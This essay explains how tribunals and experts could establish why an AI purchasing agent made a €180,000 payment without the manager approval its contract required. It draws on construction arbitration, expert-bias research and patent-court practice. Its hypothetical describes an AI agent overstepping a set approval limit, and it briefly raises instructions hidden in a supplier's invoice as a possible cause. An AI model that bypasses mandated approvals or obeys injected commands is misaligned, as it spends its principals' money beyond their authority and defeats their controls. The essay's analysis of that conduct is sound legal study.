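# How courts and arbitral tribunals could decide why an AI system misbehaved

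## What a tribunal must decide and how it hears technical experts

When an AI system causes a loss, the people involved often disagree about what the system did, how it should have behaved, and why it behaved differently. If they cannot settle, a tribunal has to decide. The tribunal may be a court or an arbitral tribunal, which is one or more private arbitrators whose decision the parties have agreed to accept. The disputed questions are technical, and judges and arbitrators are mostly lawyers, so they rely on technical experts, who need records that one side usually controls. The tribunal's decision therefore depends heavily on whether the experts can be neutral and how much access it has to the model, its records and the staff who ran it.

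In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, written for US judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) described case law on AI as limited and expected courts to examine each system on its own facts even as more cases arrive. The uses of AI they begin with are mostly facial recognition, risk scores in bail and sentencing, and social media recommendations, which are quite different from a system that spends a company's money. Arbitrators may also have decided relevant cases, but their awards are usually confidential. Lawyers therefore have to look for guidance on proof in older disputes about buildings, patents, accounting software and cars.

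### A payment nobody approved

Suppose a manufacturer buys a purchasing agent, an AI system that reads requests from staff, compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. The seller is an integrator, a firm that assembles software from other companies' parts, and it built the agent on a model licensed from a developer. Under the contract, the agent must get a named manager's approval before any payment above €50,000. It pays a supplier €180,000 without that approval, and the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering anything.

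The customer blames the integrator, which replies that its instructions were clear and the model failed to follow them. The developer says the instructions were badly worded and that the integrator had connected the agent to a payment tool that would run with or without approval. The integrator and the developer both point out that the customer's staff had changed this supplier's settings a week earlier. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) worked through a similar fictional case, in which a council, an integrator and a model developer blame one another after AI-controlled traffic signals cause accidents.

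A tribunal would have to pull five questions apart.

| Question | In the purchasing dispute |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Which payment went out, when, at whose request, and did anyone approve it outside the system? |
| What did the specification require? | Did "approval" mean a click in the software, or would an email from the manager do? |
| Did the system depart from it? | On the correct reading, was this payment a breach of the approval rule? |
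| What caused the departure? | The instructions, the model, the payment tool, the customer's settings, or a command hidden in the supplier's invoice? |
| Who is legally responsible? | Who promised what, who was careless, and who bears the loss? |

Only the first four questions are partly technical. An engineer can say what caused the payment but has no special authority on who should pay for it. Even the question about the specification is largely about interpreting words. A specification is any statement of how a system should behave that a tribunal uses to judge its conduct, such as a contract schedule, the integrator's instructions to the model, or the developer's published rules. These can conflict or be vague. In Taylor Wessing's example, the contract promised "safe, intelligent traffic management", and a court would first have to decide whether those words guaranteed a result or only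 promised reasonable skill and care.

How much anyone needs to know about the model depends on what the customer has to prove. If the integrator guaranteed that no large payment would go out unapproved, the customer can prove a breach of contract without explaining why the agent paid. It still has to show that the breach caused its loss, but that may not require examining how the model works. If the integrator promised only reasonable care, the customer has to show what the integrator did carelessly. A negligence claim normally requires that too, plus proof that the carelessness caused the harm. A product liability claim usually requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

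So a customer with a strict contract may have an easy case. An integrator that loses to that customer will want to recover the money from the developer, which is harder because it probably has to prove that the model was at fault. Different tribunals may hear the two claims. Arbitration depends on agreement, and Taylor Wessing doubts its usefulness in such disputes because it is hard to bring every party into one case. An arbitrator could find that the integrator's instructions were to blame, only for a court hearing about the same payment a year later to blame the model.

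### When the evidence runs out

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence fails to establish a fact. In a civil case, it normally falls on the party making the claim. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal must be that a fact is true. In civil cases, the fact must be more likely than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

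That standard can be hard to meet when there are three possible causes. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that the model caused the payment at 45 per cent, the integrator's instructions at 35 and the customer's settings at 20. A negligence claim against the developer fails because the cause was more probably something else, and a claim against the integrator fails for the same reason. The customer recovers nothing from either, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that the model or the integrator's instructions caused the loss.

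Real tribunals rarely reason with such exact figures. Taylor Wessing notes that English law has been sceptical of treating causation as arithmetic and suggests courts may instead ask whether each party's conduct materially increased the risk of harm. That test would help the customer here, but it would also make a developer pay damages for some failures its model did not cause.

### What there is to examine

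The model is the part of the system that turns input into output. For a purchasing agent it is nearly always a language model, which takes in text and computes what text should come next. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. No engineer wrote them, and nobody can search them for a line about approvals as they could with ordinary code. The integrator steers the model with a system prompt, which the model receives along with each task. The prompt contains standing instructions such as "Get the manager's approval before paying more than €50,000".

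A log is an automatic record of the system's inputs, outputs, times, and calls to tools such as the payment software, made by software while the system runs. A transcript is the recorded sequence of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in a single run. It sometimes includes written reasoning, which is text the model produces while working towards an answer. If the purchasing agent's transcript contains the sentence "the manager's email counts as approval", that is good evidence of what the model wrote before paying. It is less reliable evidence of why the model paid, though lawyers will be tempted to treat it as a confession. The model generated that sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, and the sentence may leave out or misstate what caused the payment.

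The same input can also give different outputs. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software commonly picks one partly at random. A different pick early on can change the rest of the run. Operators can switch off the random choice, but small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can still change the result. Runs that seem to start from the same conditions often don't, because prices have moved, a new email has arrived or the developer has updated the model. Baker and Hobart make a similar point about Google's search engine, which by some accounts changes 500 to 600 times a year.

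This limits what an expert can learn from a replay, that is, from running the same model version again under the recorded conditions to see whether the behaviour recurs. If the agent asks for approval in the replay, it may still have skipped that step on the day. Many replays can show how often it skips the step, if someone kept the right version. Taylor Wessing warns that parties may have to preserve whole computing environments, including the software libraries and hardware configuration.

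*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed a discipline for this kind of inquiry before language-model agents were in wide use. An investigator would look for faults in the training process and data, the machines that ran the system, the application around the model, and the model itself, which someone might have swapped or tampered with. The investigator would also ask whether the failure was malicious, which in the purchasing case means checking the invoice for planted instructions.

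How much of this an expert can do depends on access. With black-box access, the expert sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the logs and settings from the system's actual use, and white-box access adds the weights and training records. In the purchasing dispute, the customer has its own emails and payment records, the integrator has the system prompt and tool settings, and only the developer has the weights. Baggili and Behzadan suggested that an investigator denied access to a model could build and test an imitation of it, but the expert would have to say how closely the imitation approximates the original.

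### Ways of hearing experts

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, each side usually chooses and pays its own experts, known as party-appointed experts. These experts usually still owe the tribunal a duty of independence. In England, the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* of the Civil Procedure Rules places the expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to the client, and no party may call an expert without the court's permission. Parties and arbitrators commonly refer to the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), which apply if the parties agree to them or the arbitrators adopt them. Where they apply, a party-appointed expert's report must set out the expert's instructions, methods and ties to the parties, and include a statement of independence. People in construction arbitration have long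 argued about whether payment biases experts' opinions anyway.

Even honest experts can write reports that do not address each other's points. ExpertsDirect (2023), a firm that supplies expert witnesses, describes this happening because each side's expert used different data and methods. In a dispute over an AI system, the customer's expert might test today's version of the model while the developer's expert discusses how an earlier version was trained. Both the English and the IBA rules let the tribunal order the experts to meet and write down where they agree and disagree. In England their agreement does not bind the parties unless the parties expressly accept it.

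In US federal courts, the judge first decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether a contested expert may testify at all. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. A 2023 amendment stressed that the opinion must not go further than the method supports. This standard governs only admission, so an expert who is allowed to testify may still fail to persuade the judge or jury at trial.

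Judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method, its error rate and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), an expert blamed a tyre blowout on a defect after ruling out other causes with his own four-factor test. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was entitled to exclude his testimony. An expert who reads one transcript and says why the agent paid could be challenged on the same ground. A federal appeals court admitted results from STRmix, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, after noting more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and tests in which the program correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1 per cent of the time. An expert who uses a model's internal activity to explain a payment should expect questions about whether the method has a comparable record.

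A separate proposal, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers as equivalent to expert opinion, such as a program's analysis of the agent's transcripts. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it was more than three years from taking effect.

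The tribunal can instead choose its own expert. ExpertsDirect associates this practice with arbitration in continental Europe, but US judges can also do it under *Rule 706*. In most US civil cases, the parties share the cost of the court's expert as the court directs, and they can still call their own experts. The National Institute of Justice's *Federal Rules of Evidence Regarding Expert Witnesses* explains that the court's expert must also face cross-examination. Under the IBA rules, the arbitrators set the expert's questions after consulting the parties, who may respond to the report, and the arbitrators then weigh it for themselves. A tribunal's expert has no client to please, but a lone expert's mistake may go unnoticed. A party that dislikes the report will also often hire its own expert, which cancels the savings from using only one.

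England also has the single joint expert, whom both sides instruct together. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction on Part 35, courts must consider, among other things, whether the subject is settled knowledge or one where experts are likely to differ. By that test, one joint expert could well reconstruct the payment from the logs, but opposing experts seem better suited to addressing why the model departed from its instructions.

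In concurrent evidence, those opposing experts testify before the tribunal together. ExpertsDirect traces the practice to Australia, where lawyers call it hot-tubbing. In the English version, the judge works through an agenda drawn from the experts' written disagreements and asks both experts for their views on each point. The judge may invite one expert to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. The lawyers then question both experts, after which the judge may summarise the two positions and ask the experts to correct the summary. The method suits disputes over causes because an expert who says "the model misread the email" must answer at once when the other asks how often the model repeated the error in replays.

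Finally, the parties can agree to refer one question to an expert and be bound by the answer, which lawyers call expert determination. It works best for a narrow question of fact, such as whether the approval field was empty when the payment was sent. However, a wrong answer is usually hard to undo.

### Getting at the system

These experts can do little without evidence. Disclosure, which Americans call discovery, is the duty to hand over relevant documents and data to the other side. The IBA rules define a document to include a "program or data of any kind", which seems wide enough to cover logs, system prompts and even weights. But a request must be narrow and specific, and the arbitrators can refuse it if complying would be unreasonably burdensome or if there are compelling grounds of commercial or technical confidentiality. They can also inspect a system themselves or have an expert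 inspect it.

Under the IBA rules, the parties may examine whatever the tribunal's expert has examined. A developer that wants to show its model only to a neutral expert would therefore have to ask for special confidentiality terms, which the arbitrators have power to set. English courts can order a party to write up information that the other side cannot reasonably get, with enough detail about the tests and assumptions behind it for the other side to judge what it means. Such an order could make a developer disclose its internal test results without handing over the model.

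Arbitrators may infer that evidence would have hurt a party if the party withholds it without a satisfactory explanation, either after they have ordered its production or after the party has failed to object in time to a request for it. The customer could use that inference against a developer that withholds its logs. The inference helps much less if the logs no longer exist, because a reasonable showing that a document has been lost or destroyed is a ground for refusing to order its production. A customer that wants the agent's records therefore has to request their preservation before routine deletion removes them.

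## Construction arbitration and the independence of paid experts

Arbitrators have spent decades working out why large building projects ran late or went wrong. A hospital or a refinery involves an owner, designers, a main contractor and dozens of subcontractors, and when it opens late, each can usually blame someone else. The evidence is years of drawings, emails, site diaries and revised schedules. In *Ineffective Use of Expert Evidence in Construction Arbitration*, the arbitrator Doug Jones (2020) describes experts on delay and cost as "sorters of facts", who organise this record before they apply any method to it.

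The dispute over the purchasing agent is similar but smaller, with a customer, an integrator, a developer, a long log, and several theories about what caused the payment. The comparison is imperfect because the developer may have withdrawn the model version that made the payment, whereas engineers can usually go back and inspect a wall. Experts on language models also have far fewer accepted methods than delay experts, who have a handful.

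### How two honest experts disagree

Suppose a contractor promises to finish a laboratory in week 50 and finishes it in week 60. The contract lets the owner deduct €100,000 for each week of delay that the owner did not cause. The owner sent the electrical drawings eight weeks late, and the contractor finished the roof ten weeks late. The last stage, fitting out and testing, takes 20 weeks. It cannot start until the roof is on and the switchgear, which controls the power supply, has arrived.

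| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sends drawings | Week 10 | Week 18 |
| Switchgear arrives | Week 30 | Week 38 |
| Contractor finishes roof | Week 30 | Week 40 |
| Laboratory is ready | Week 50 | Week 60 |

The contractor's lawyers ask their expert how much delay could be expected from the late drawings when they arrived. She uses a method called time impact analysis. She takes the contractor's schedule for week 18, which still shows the roof finishing on time, and moves the switchgear to week 38. Fitting out would then end in week 58. On her analysis, the drawings account for eight weeks of delay, and the owner can deduct only €200,000.

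The owner's lawyers ask their expert what actually delayed the building. He works from site diaries, which show that the switchgear arrived in week 38 and sat in storage until the roof was ready. He then removes the late drawings from the sequence of events. He finds that the laboratory would still have opened in week 60 because of the roof, so the drawings caused no delay and the owner can deduct €1 million. Specialists call this method a collapsed as-built analysis.

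Neither expert has lied or made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree partly about the law, because some contracts give the contractor extra time for the likely effect of an event and others for its actual effect. They also relied on different facts. If the contractor's crane broke down in week 15, the schedule for week 18 was probably already wrong. Once the contractor's expert corrects that schedule to show the roof finishing in week 40, she finds no delay from the drawings, even using her own method.

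The contractor's managers could answer that they left the crane unrepaired because there was no point in hurrying the roof while they waited for the switchgear. If the tribunal believes them, the owner's expert has a weaker argument, because the roof would have gone up sooner if the drawings had come on time.

Experts on the purchasing agent could likewise answer different questions. The developer's expert might rewrite the system prompt, run the agent a thousand times, see almost no unapproved payments and blame the integrator's instructions. The integrator's expert might keep the original prompt, swap in another company's model, get a similar result and blame the developer. Both results could be correct, since either change alone might have prevented the payment.

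### What people in arbitration think of experts

Differences like these are hard to tell apart from bias, which may be one reason opinion about party-appointed experts is mixed. The law firm BCLP (2021) surveyed people involved in arbitration and found that 96 per cent thought it important that parties could rely on their own experts, and 52 per cent did not want greater control over their use. *Party-Appointed Experts in International Arbitration* (Daily Jus, 2022) reports that 51 per cent in the same survey agreed that these experts are "hired guns" or something close to it. But 44 per cent of BCLP's respondents were expert witnesses, so many of those who rejected greater control would have been subject to it.

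In a 2019 survey of expert witnesses cited by Daily Jus, 25 per cent said a client had pressed them to change a report in a way that damaged their impartiality, and 41 per cent said they had come across an expert they considered a hired gun.

The School of International Arbitration's *2012 International Arbitration Survey* (2012), based on 710 questionnaires, found that parties appointed the experts in 90 per cent of arbitrations that used them and tribunals in 10 per cent. Respondents' preferences were much more evenly split: 43 per cent thought party-appointed experts were more effective, 31 per cent thought tribunal-appointed experts were, and 26 per cent saw no difference. Civil-law lawyers were more likely than common-law lawyers to favour tribunal-appointed experts, by 43 per cent to 19 per cent.

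The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) collected 419 responses for its *Report on Party-Appointed Expert Witnesses in International Arbitration* (2026). It asked how often lawyers "over-instruct" experts, meaning that their instructions improperly shape or restrict the expert's opinion. Among the experts, 73 per cent answered never or not often, but 60 per cent of outside lawyers and every in-house lawyer answered often or very often. Few in-house lawyers took part, and Ciarb warns that all these figures are perceptions. Still, the outside lawyers' answer is hard to dismiss because they were describing what lawyers like them do.

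### Testing experts for bias

Surveys cannot show whether working for one side changes an expert's opinion. Real cases don't settle it either, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving their participants. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests used to assess sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back for what looked like paid work on a real legal case.

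The researchers randomly told the 108 experts who returned that they were working for the prosecution or the defence, and gave everyone the same files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts earned $400 and spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent the expert's side. Only four guessed that the case was fake.

One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires a fair amount of judgement. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than experts who thought they worked for the defence. In 29 per cent of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary measurement error should produce less than 3 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, a more standardised test. Across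 both tests, the largest average difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual conventions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert leaned towards the side that hired them. But those who leaned that way seem not to have noticed. After the researchers showed the participants their scores, experts in public-sector jobs thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts blamed younger ones.

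Later experiments have had more mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 study in which McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists to review a police interview with a child. The experts planned testimony that favoured their own side only when the interviewer had not asked obviously leading questions. Their ratings of the child's accuracy and of the interview's quality did not depend significantly on who had hired them.

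In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 German psychologists and psychology students play the part of hired experts. The side that hired them did not significantly affect how credible they rated an allegation, but it did affect which evidence they picked out as most important. That effect was small and only just statistically significant. Asking participants to fill in a structured table comparing the competing explanations did not reduce it.

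This kind of bias would be hard to catch in an AI dispute. If the purchasing agent made 3,000 payments, each expert has to choose which transcripts to discuss. The opposing party can check an expert's calculations, but would find it harder to spot a slanted selection without reading most of the other transcripts.

Experts may also choose sides before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. About 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group strongly opposed the death penalty. None would do the reverse. AI researchers also have strong views about the companies that build the models, so some may be willing to testify only against developers and others only for them.

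None of these experiments involved engineers. The grant abstract for the allegiance research, published on Grantome, only predicts that experts in any discipline are "probably vulnerable" for similar reasons. The nearest evidence comes from Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror, who tested 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. Berney-Edwards, in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*, writes that all of them analysed the same hard drive, but some heard that the suspect had confessed and others that the police thought someone had framed her. Their findings varied with what they had heard. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* adds that consistency between examiners was low. The experiment tested the effect of background information rather than pay, but a party-appointed expert gets both from the same client.

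Construction and AI experts could be more biased toward the side that hired them than the experts in Murrie's experiment were, since they may work with one legal team for years and hope for more work from it. They could also be less biased, because an opposing expert will check their report for mistakes. A reasonable guess is that bias has little effect when an expert reads the time of a payment from a log, and more when the expert explains why the model made the payment.

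### Making experts answer the same question

Jones (2023), in *'Hired Guns'*, proposes a procedure that would have cleared up much of the laboratory dispute before the hearing:

1. The parties say early which fields need experts and who the experts will be.
2. The tribunal settles one list of questions for each field, with help from the experts.
3. The experts wait until the documents and witness statements are in, then work from the same data.
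4. They meet, ideally without lawyers, and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree.
5. Each expert writes an individual report, but only on the disagreements.
6. Each expert replies by working out what the answer would be on the other's assumptions and method.

In the laboratory case, the last step would require the contractor's expert to state that, if the roof was already running late in week 18, the drawings caused no delay. The owner's expert would have to state how his answer changes if the contractor deliberately slowed work on the roof. The tribunal could then decide what happened to the crane and see which answer follows.

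Respondents to the School of International Arbitration's survey reported that, in arbitrations, parties filed their expert reports along with their legal arguments and witness statements 53 per cent of the time. An expert who writes at that stage may have seen only one side's evidence. Over half of respondents said tribunals told experts to confer before the hearing in a quarter of their arbitrations or fewer. The practice was much more common in Britain, where 70 per cent of respondents saw it in at least half their cases, than in the United States, where 16 per cent did.

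Support for having experts confer early now seems broad. In Ciarb's survey, between 81 and 90 per cent of each professional group wanted tribunals to require early meetings on shared data and methods. Most in each group also wanted tribunals to put questions to the experts after the first reports. Of all respondents, 84 per cent thought lawyers should have little or no part in drafting joint reports.

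The best result Jones describes came in a dispute worth more than $1 billion over a nuclear power plant, in which he was an arbitrator. Three weeks before the hearing, the opposing experts on disruption, meaning work that took more effort than planned, agreed on both the method and the amount. Their figure differed from either party's original figure, and neither party objected. Jones calls that degree of agreement exceptional. It is also a single case, and he designed the procedure he is reporting on.

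Sharing data would be harder in the purchasing agent case than in a building dispute, where both sides have site records. Experts on the agent cannot work from the same material until the developer hands over its records or lets the other side's expert test the model. Jones wants experts to help identify what the parties should disclose, which would be especially useful here because lawyers may not know which records exist.

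Hiring experts early can compromise their independence. *Expert Evidence In Construction Disputes*, by the Swiss law firm Schellenberg Wittmer (2025), recommends early involvement partly so that lawyers can plead "in the knowledge that the expert's evidence will be fully supportive". If the expert is independent, lawyers should not be able to know this before the evidence is in. *Redefining the Role and Value of Expert Evidence in International Arbitration* (Jones, 2024) distinguishes expert witnesses from "shadow" experts, who advise a party privately and owe their first duty to it, but notes that one person may do both jobs. A customer could separate the roles by hiring one specialist to get the logs preserved and another to testify, but that costs more and takes up two people from a small field.

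A joint statement can also badly damage a client's case, as happened in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A psychologist acting for a man injured in a road accident signed a joint statement, but later said that it did not reflect what she had agreed and that she had felt pressured to sign. Her client had to settle for much less, and the UK Supreme Court allowed him to sue her for negligence. An AI expert who agrees over the phone that "the model behaved as designed" could do similar damage, because the phrase could mean either that the software did not crash or that the payment was permitted.

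### What concurrent evidence adds

Supporters of concurrent evidence, in which experts testify together, think experts exaggerate less when sitting beside someone who understands the subject. Some people the School of International Arbitration interviewed called this peer pressure. In its survey, 60 per cent of respondents had seen concurrent evidence used, mostly in five cases or fewer, and 62 per cent wanted it used more often.

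The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the English civil courts, reviewed the practice in 2016 and broadly supported it. Judges who had used it generally thought it saved time and made the experts easier to compare. An earlier pilot in Manchester drew similar reactions, though it covered few cases. Both reviews relied mainly on participants' opinions, so they do not show that tribunals reached more accurate decisions.

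Ciarb's respondents were fairly evenly divided between concurrent evidence, in which the experts testify together, and ordinary cross-examination. In-house lawyers leaned towards cross-examination. Jones thinks testifying together can be "too little, too late" if the experts have spent a year answering different questions. Schellenberg Wittmer advises lawyers to agree to it only if their expert is resilient and engaging enough, which suggests that a confident speaker may do better than a shy one with the stronger analysis. The tribunal also has to understand the subject well enough to lead the discussion. In the purchasing agent case, it might ask both experts before the hearing to explain what a replay can prove.

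### Penalties and conflicts of interest

The usual penalty for a partisan expert is that the tribunal stops believing them. In BCLP's survey, 93 per cent of respondents thought a tribunal should give limited weight to an expert who breaches the duty of independence. In *Van Oord v Allseas* (2015), an English case about a gas pipeline, the judge listed twelve reasons for treating the claimants' cost expert as worthless, including his habit of taking their claims at face value. Disbelief hurts the client more than the expert, although a public judgment like this can also damage the expert's career.

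Arbitrations are private, so a bad performance there may not damage an expert's reputation as it might in court. Arbitrators also have little power over the expert personally. Schellenberg Wittmer reports that tribunals exclude party-appointed experts only in highly exceptional circumstances, partly because the other side's expert can challenge their evidence. Tribunals can, however, make the party that hired the expert pay more of the costs. In the School of International Arbitration's survey, 96 per cent of respondents thought tribunals should take improper conduct by a party or its lawyers into account when dividing costs.

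In a German arbitration, the parties had agreed to disclose everything their experts reviewed. One side failed to do so, and in 2011 a Frankfurt court set aside the whole award. Parties to an AI dispute should therefore think carefully before promising to disclose everything an expert sees, particularly if the expert will have free access to a company's internal systems.

A conflict of interest can rule an expert out. In *Secretariat v A Company* (2021), the English Court of Appeal dealt with a consulting group that was working for and against the same client, the developer of a petrochemical plant. When a contractor brought an arbitration over delays, the client hired Secretariat's Singapore company as its delay expert. The project management firm then brought its own arbitration against the client over unpaid fees, and the client counterclaimed for delay. The firm hired Secretariat's London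 company as its expert on the sums in dispute.

The Singapore company had confirmed that it had no conflict of interest and would avoid creating one. The Court of Appeal held that this promise bound the whole group, and it upheld an order stopping the London company from acting for the project manager. The first judge had found that the expert owed the client a fiduciary duty, a strict legal duty of loyalty, but the Court of Appeal saw no need to decide that. It also accepted that an expert can act for a large company in one case and against it in another. But these two arbitrations overlapped too much, since both were about the same plant and some of the same delays.

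The court's reliance on the contract could be a problem in AI disputes. Few people understand how large language models fail, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, taken its research money or depend on it for access to models. A developer could hire several consulting firms for small jobs, have each promise to avoid conflicts of interest, and leave a customer with few experts to hire. Firms should probably limit such promises to the same incident or the same model. Otherwise, a firm that runs a safety test for a developer one year could be unable to help an unrelated customer the next.

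Tribunals would also have to accept some experts who are not fully independent. They could ask for more detail about funding and model access than the IBA rules require. Jones worries about repeat appointments in niche fields, because an expert who depends on one client for work stands to gain from that client's success. An employee who left a developer five years ago seems less of a concern than a consultant who earns half their income from the developer.

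### Why parties keep their own experts

Tribunals could respond to these problems by choosing the experts themselves, but Schellenberg Wittmer warns that on cutting-edge questions a tribunal's expert may promote their own published theory and leave out other respectable views. That risk looks serious for language models. Researchers still disagree about how much a model's written reasoning reveals about why it acted, so a tribunal that appoints its own expert may hear only one side of that disagreement.

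Party-appointed experts have a reason to look for such weaknesses. In the laboratory case, the contractor's expert would probably never have mentioned the broken crane, but the owner's expert had every reason to find it. Jones adds that lawyers are sometimes reluctant to cross-examine a tribunal's expert for fear of seeming to criticise the judge. They don't have that worry with an expert paid by the other side. In the School of International Arbitration's survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought cross-examination was usually or always an effective way to test expert evidence.

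But this defence assumes that both experts can examine the evidence. If the developer's expert can run the original model and the customer's expert has only a few transcripts, the customer's expert can criticise the tests but not repeat them. Giving the customer's expert better access would then help the tribunal more than another statement of independence.

### Getting a technical answer early

Arbitration can take years, and construction contracts often provide a quicker step before it. Under the 2017 standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the parties appoint a dispute board of one or three people near the start of the project. The board visits the site and follows the work. If a party refers a dispute to it, the board normally has 84 days to decide. The parties must comply with the decision immediately, but either can object within 28 days and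 take the dispute to arbitration.

In Britain, the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 lets a party to most construction contracts refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator, who may be an engineer or surveyor, normally has 28 days to decide. English courts will generally enforce the decision even if the adjudicator got the facts or the law wrong, so the losing side usually has to pay even if it plans to contest the result. A court or arbitral tribunal can later consider the whole dispute afresh.

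The Act does not cover an ordinary contract for an AI system, so the parties would have to write a similar procedure into their contract. The Society for Computers and Law published one for technology disputes in 2019, with a target of about three months. In the purchasing dispute, an adjudicator who understood software could quickly establish whether the approval field was empty and whether the payment tool would have run without it. Those findings might be enough to settle the customer's claim against the integrator.

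An adjudicator would find it much harder to decide in 28 days whether the model or the system prompt was at fault. The adjudicator might need hundreds of replays on a model that only the developer can run, and a developer with good lawyers can easily spend a month negotiating confidentiality terms. A standing board would be better prepared, because it could see the agent working and agree on what to log before anything went wrong. A board makes sense for a government running a benefits system for ten years, but paying one to watch a single company's purchasing software would probably cost more than the occasional bad payment.

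## Patent disputes, neutral experts and technically trained judges

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using the invention defined in its numbered claims. In an infringement case, the court interprets those claims and then decides whether the accused product does what they describe. A tribunal in the purchasing dispute would similarly interpret the approval rule and then decide whether the €180,000 payment broke it. The accused product may be a microprocessor or a drug, and *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013) ranks patent cases among the most complex that US federal trial judges supervise.

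Construction tribunals get most of their technical help from experts the parties pay, but patent courts have done more to find their own. A US judge can appoint an expert to testify or an adviser who only explains the technology, some European courts have engineers as judges, and Chinese courts use technical investigators.

### Experts who testify for the court

Under Rule 706, a US federal judge can ask the parties to nominate an expert or choose one without them. The parties can read the expert's findings and question the expert under oath before trial, then cross-examine the expert at trial. The judge can decide whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. The expert's opinion does not bind the judge or the jury, so a party that thinks it is wrong has to persuade them at trial. A later challenge usually fails because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

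Judges seldom use this power. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 (20 per cent) had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87 per cent of those who answered another question thought such experts could help in some cases, and the example they gave most often was patent cases.

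Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why courts so rarely appointed neutral experts. Fifty said that few cases were unusual enough to need one. Thirty-nine cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties present the evidence and the judge stays out of it. Fewer mentioned trouble finding someone neutral, trouble getting the expert paid, or noticing the need too late. The survey began in 1988, but the practice seems to have stayed rare. Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed as a neutral expert on damages, still described it as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

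The judges who appointed experts usually found them on their own. In 41 of 66 cases the parties suggested no names, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. A few judges appointed friends, and one took suggestions from his wife, who worked in the field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had done any harm, but they warned that the people a judge met while practising law may hold a narrow range of views. A judge who asked contacts to recommend an expert on language models might easily end up with a former consultant to an AI developer.

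Of 58 judges who described the outcome of a case with a court-appointed expert, 51 said the disputed issue came out as the expert had advised, and only two said it did not. Judges tend to appoint an expert when the parties' own evidence has failed or reached a deadlock, so almost any credible new evidence would decide the matter, and the high rate of agreement need not mean that judges deferred blindly. One judge did say that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case," but 21 of the 51 volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the main one.

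In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a dispute over copied software, the trial judge appointed a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and let him suggest changes to the legal test. The losing side argued on appeal that the judge had relied on him too heavily. The appeal court disagreed because the expert had explained the programs but the judge had still made the decision.

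It is harder to check how a jury uses a court-appointed expert, since jurors do not give reasons. In *Monolithic Power v. O2 Micro*, an appeal court accepted that such an expert could testify before a patent jury. Calkins, Lange and Flores LaBoy thought the decision left worries about undue influence largely unresolved (*Court-Appointed Experts in Patent Infringement Cases*, 2009).

### Advisers who give no evidence

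A US judge who wants help understanding the parties' evidence can instead appoint a technical adviser, who tutors the judge privately and does not testify. The role and its dangers are visible in *TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp.* (2002), a decision by the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals.

TechSearch owned a patent on a microprocessor that could imitate other microprocessors and run their software, and it said that Intel's P6 chips used the invention. The trial judge appointed Dr Hearn to explain the terminology and theory in the evidence, and then ruled for Intel without a trial. TechSearch suspected that Hearn, not the judge, had decided the case. Hearn had bought computer equipment and software, billed time to "research", and never filed the promised statement that he had kept to his instructions.

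The Federal Circuit found no proof that Hearn had run experiments of his own, and it upheld the ruling. It also held that TechSearch had no right to cross-examine him, because he had supplied no evidence. But it set out safeguards for future cases, drawn from a dissenting opinion in an earlier case:

- The judge should choose the adviser openly and deal with any objections about bias or qualifications. The names would typically come from the parties' lawyers, with any suggestions from the judge.
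- The judge should define and limit the adviser's duties, presumably in writing, and show the parties.
- The adviser should not bring in information from outside the case record, apart from general knowledge of the technology.
- A report or other record should make clear what the adviser taught the judge.

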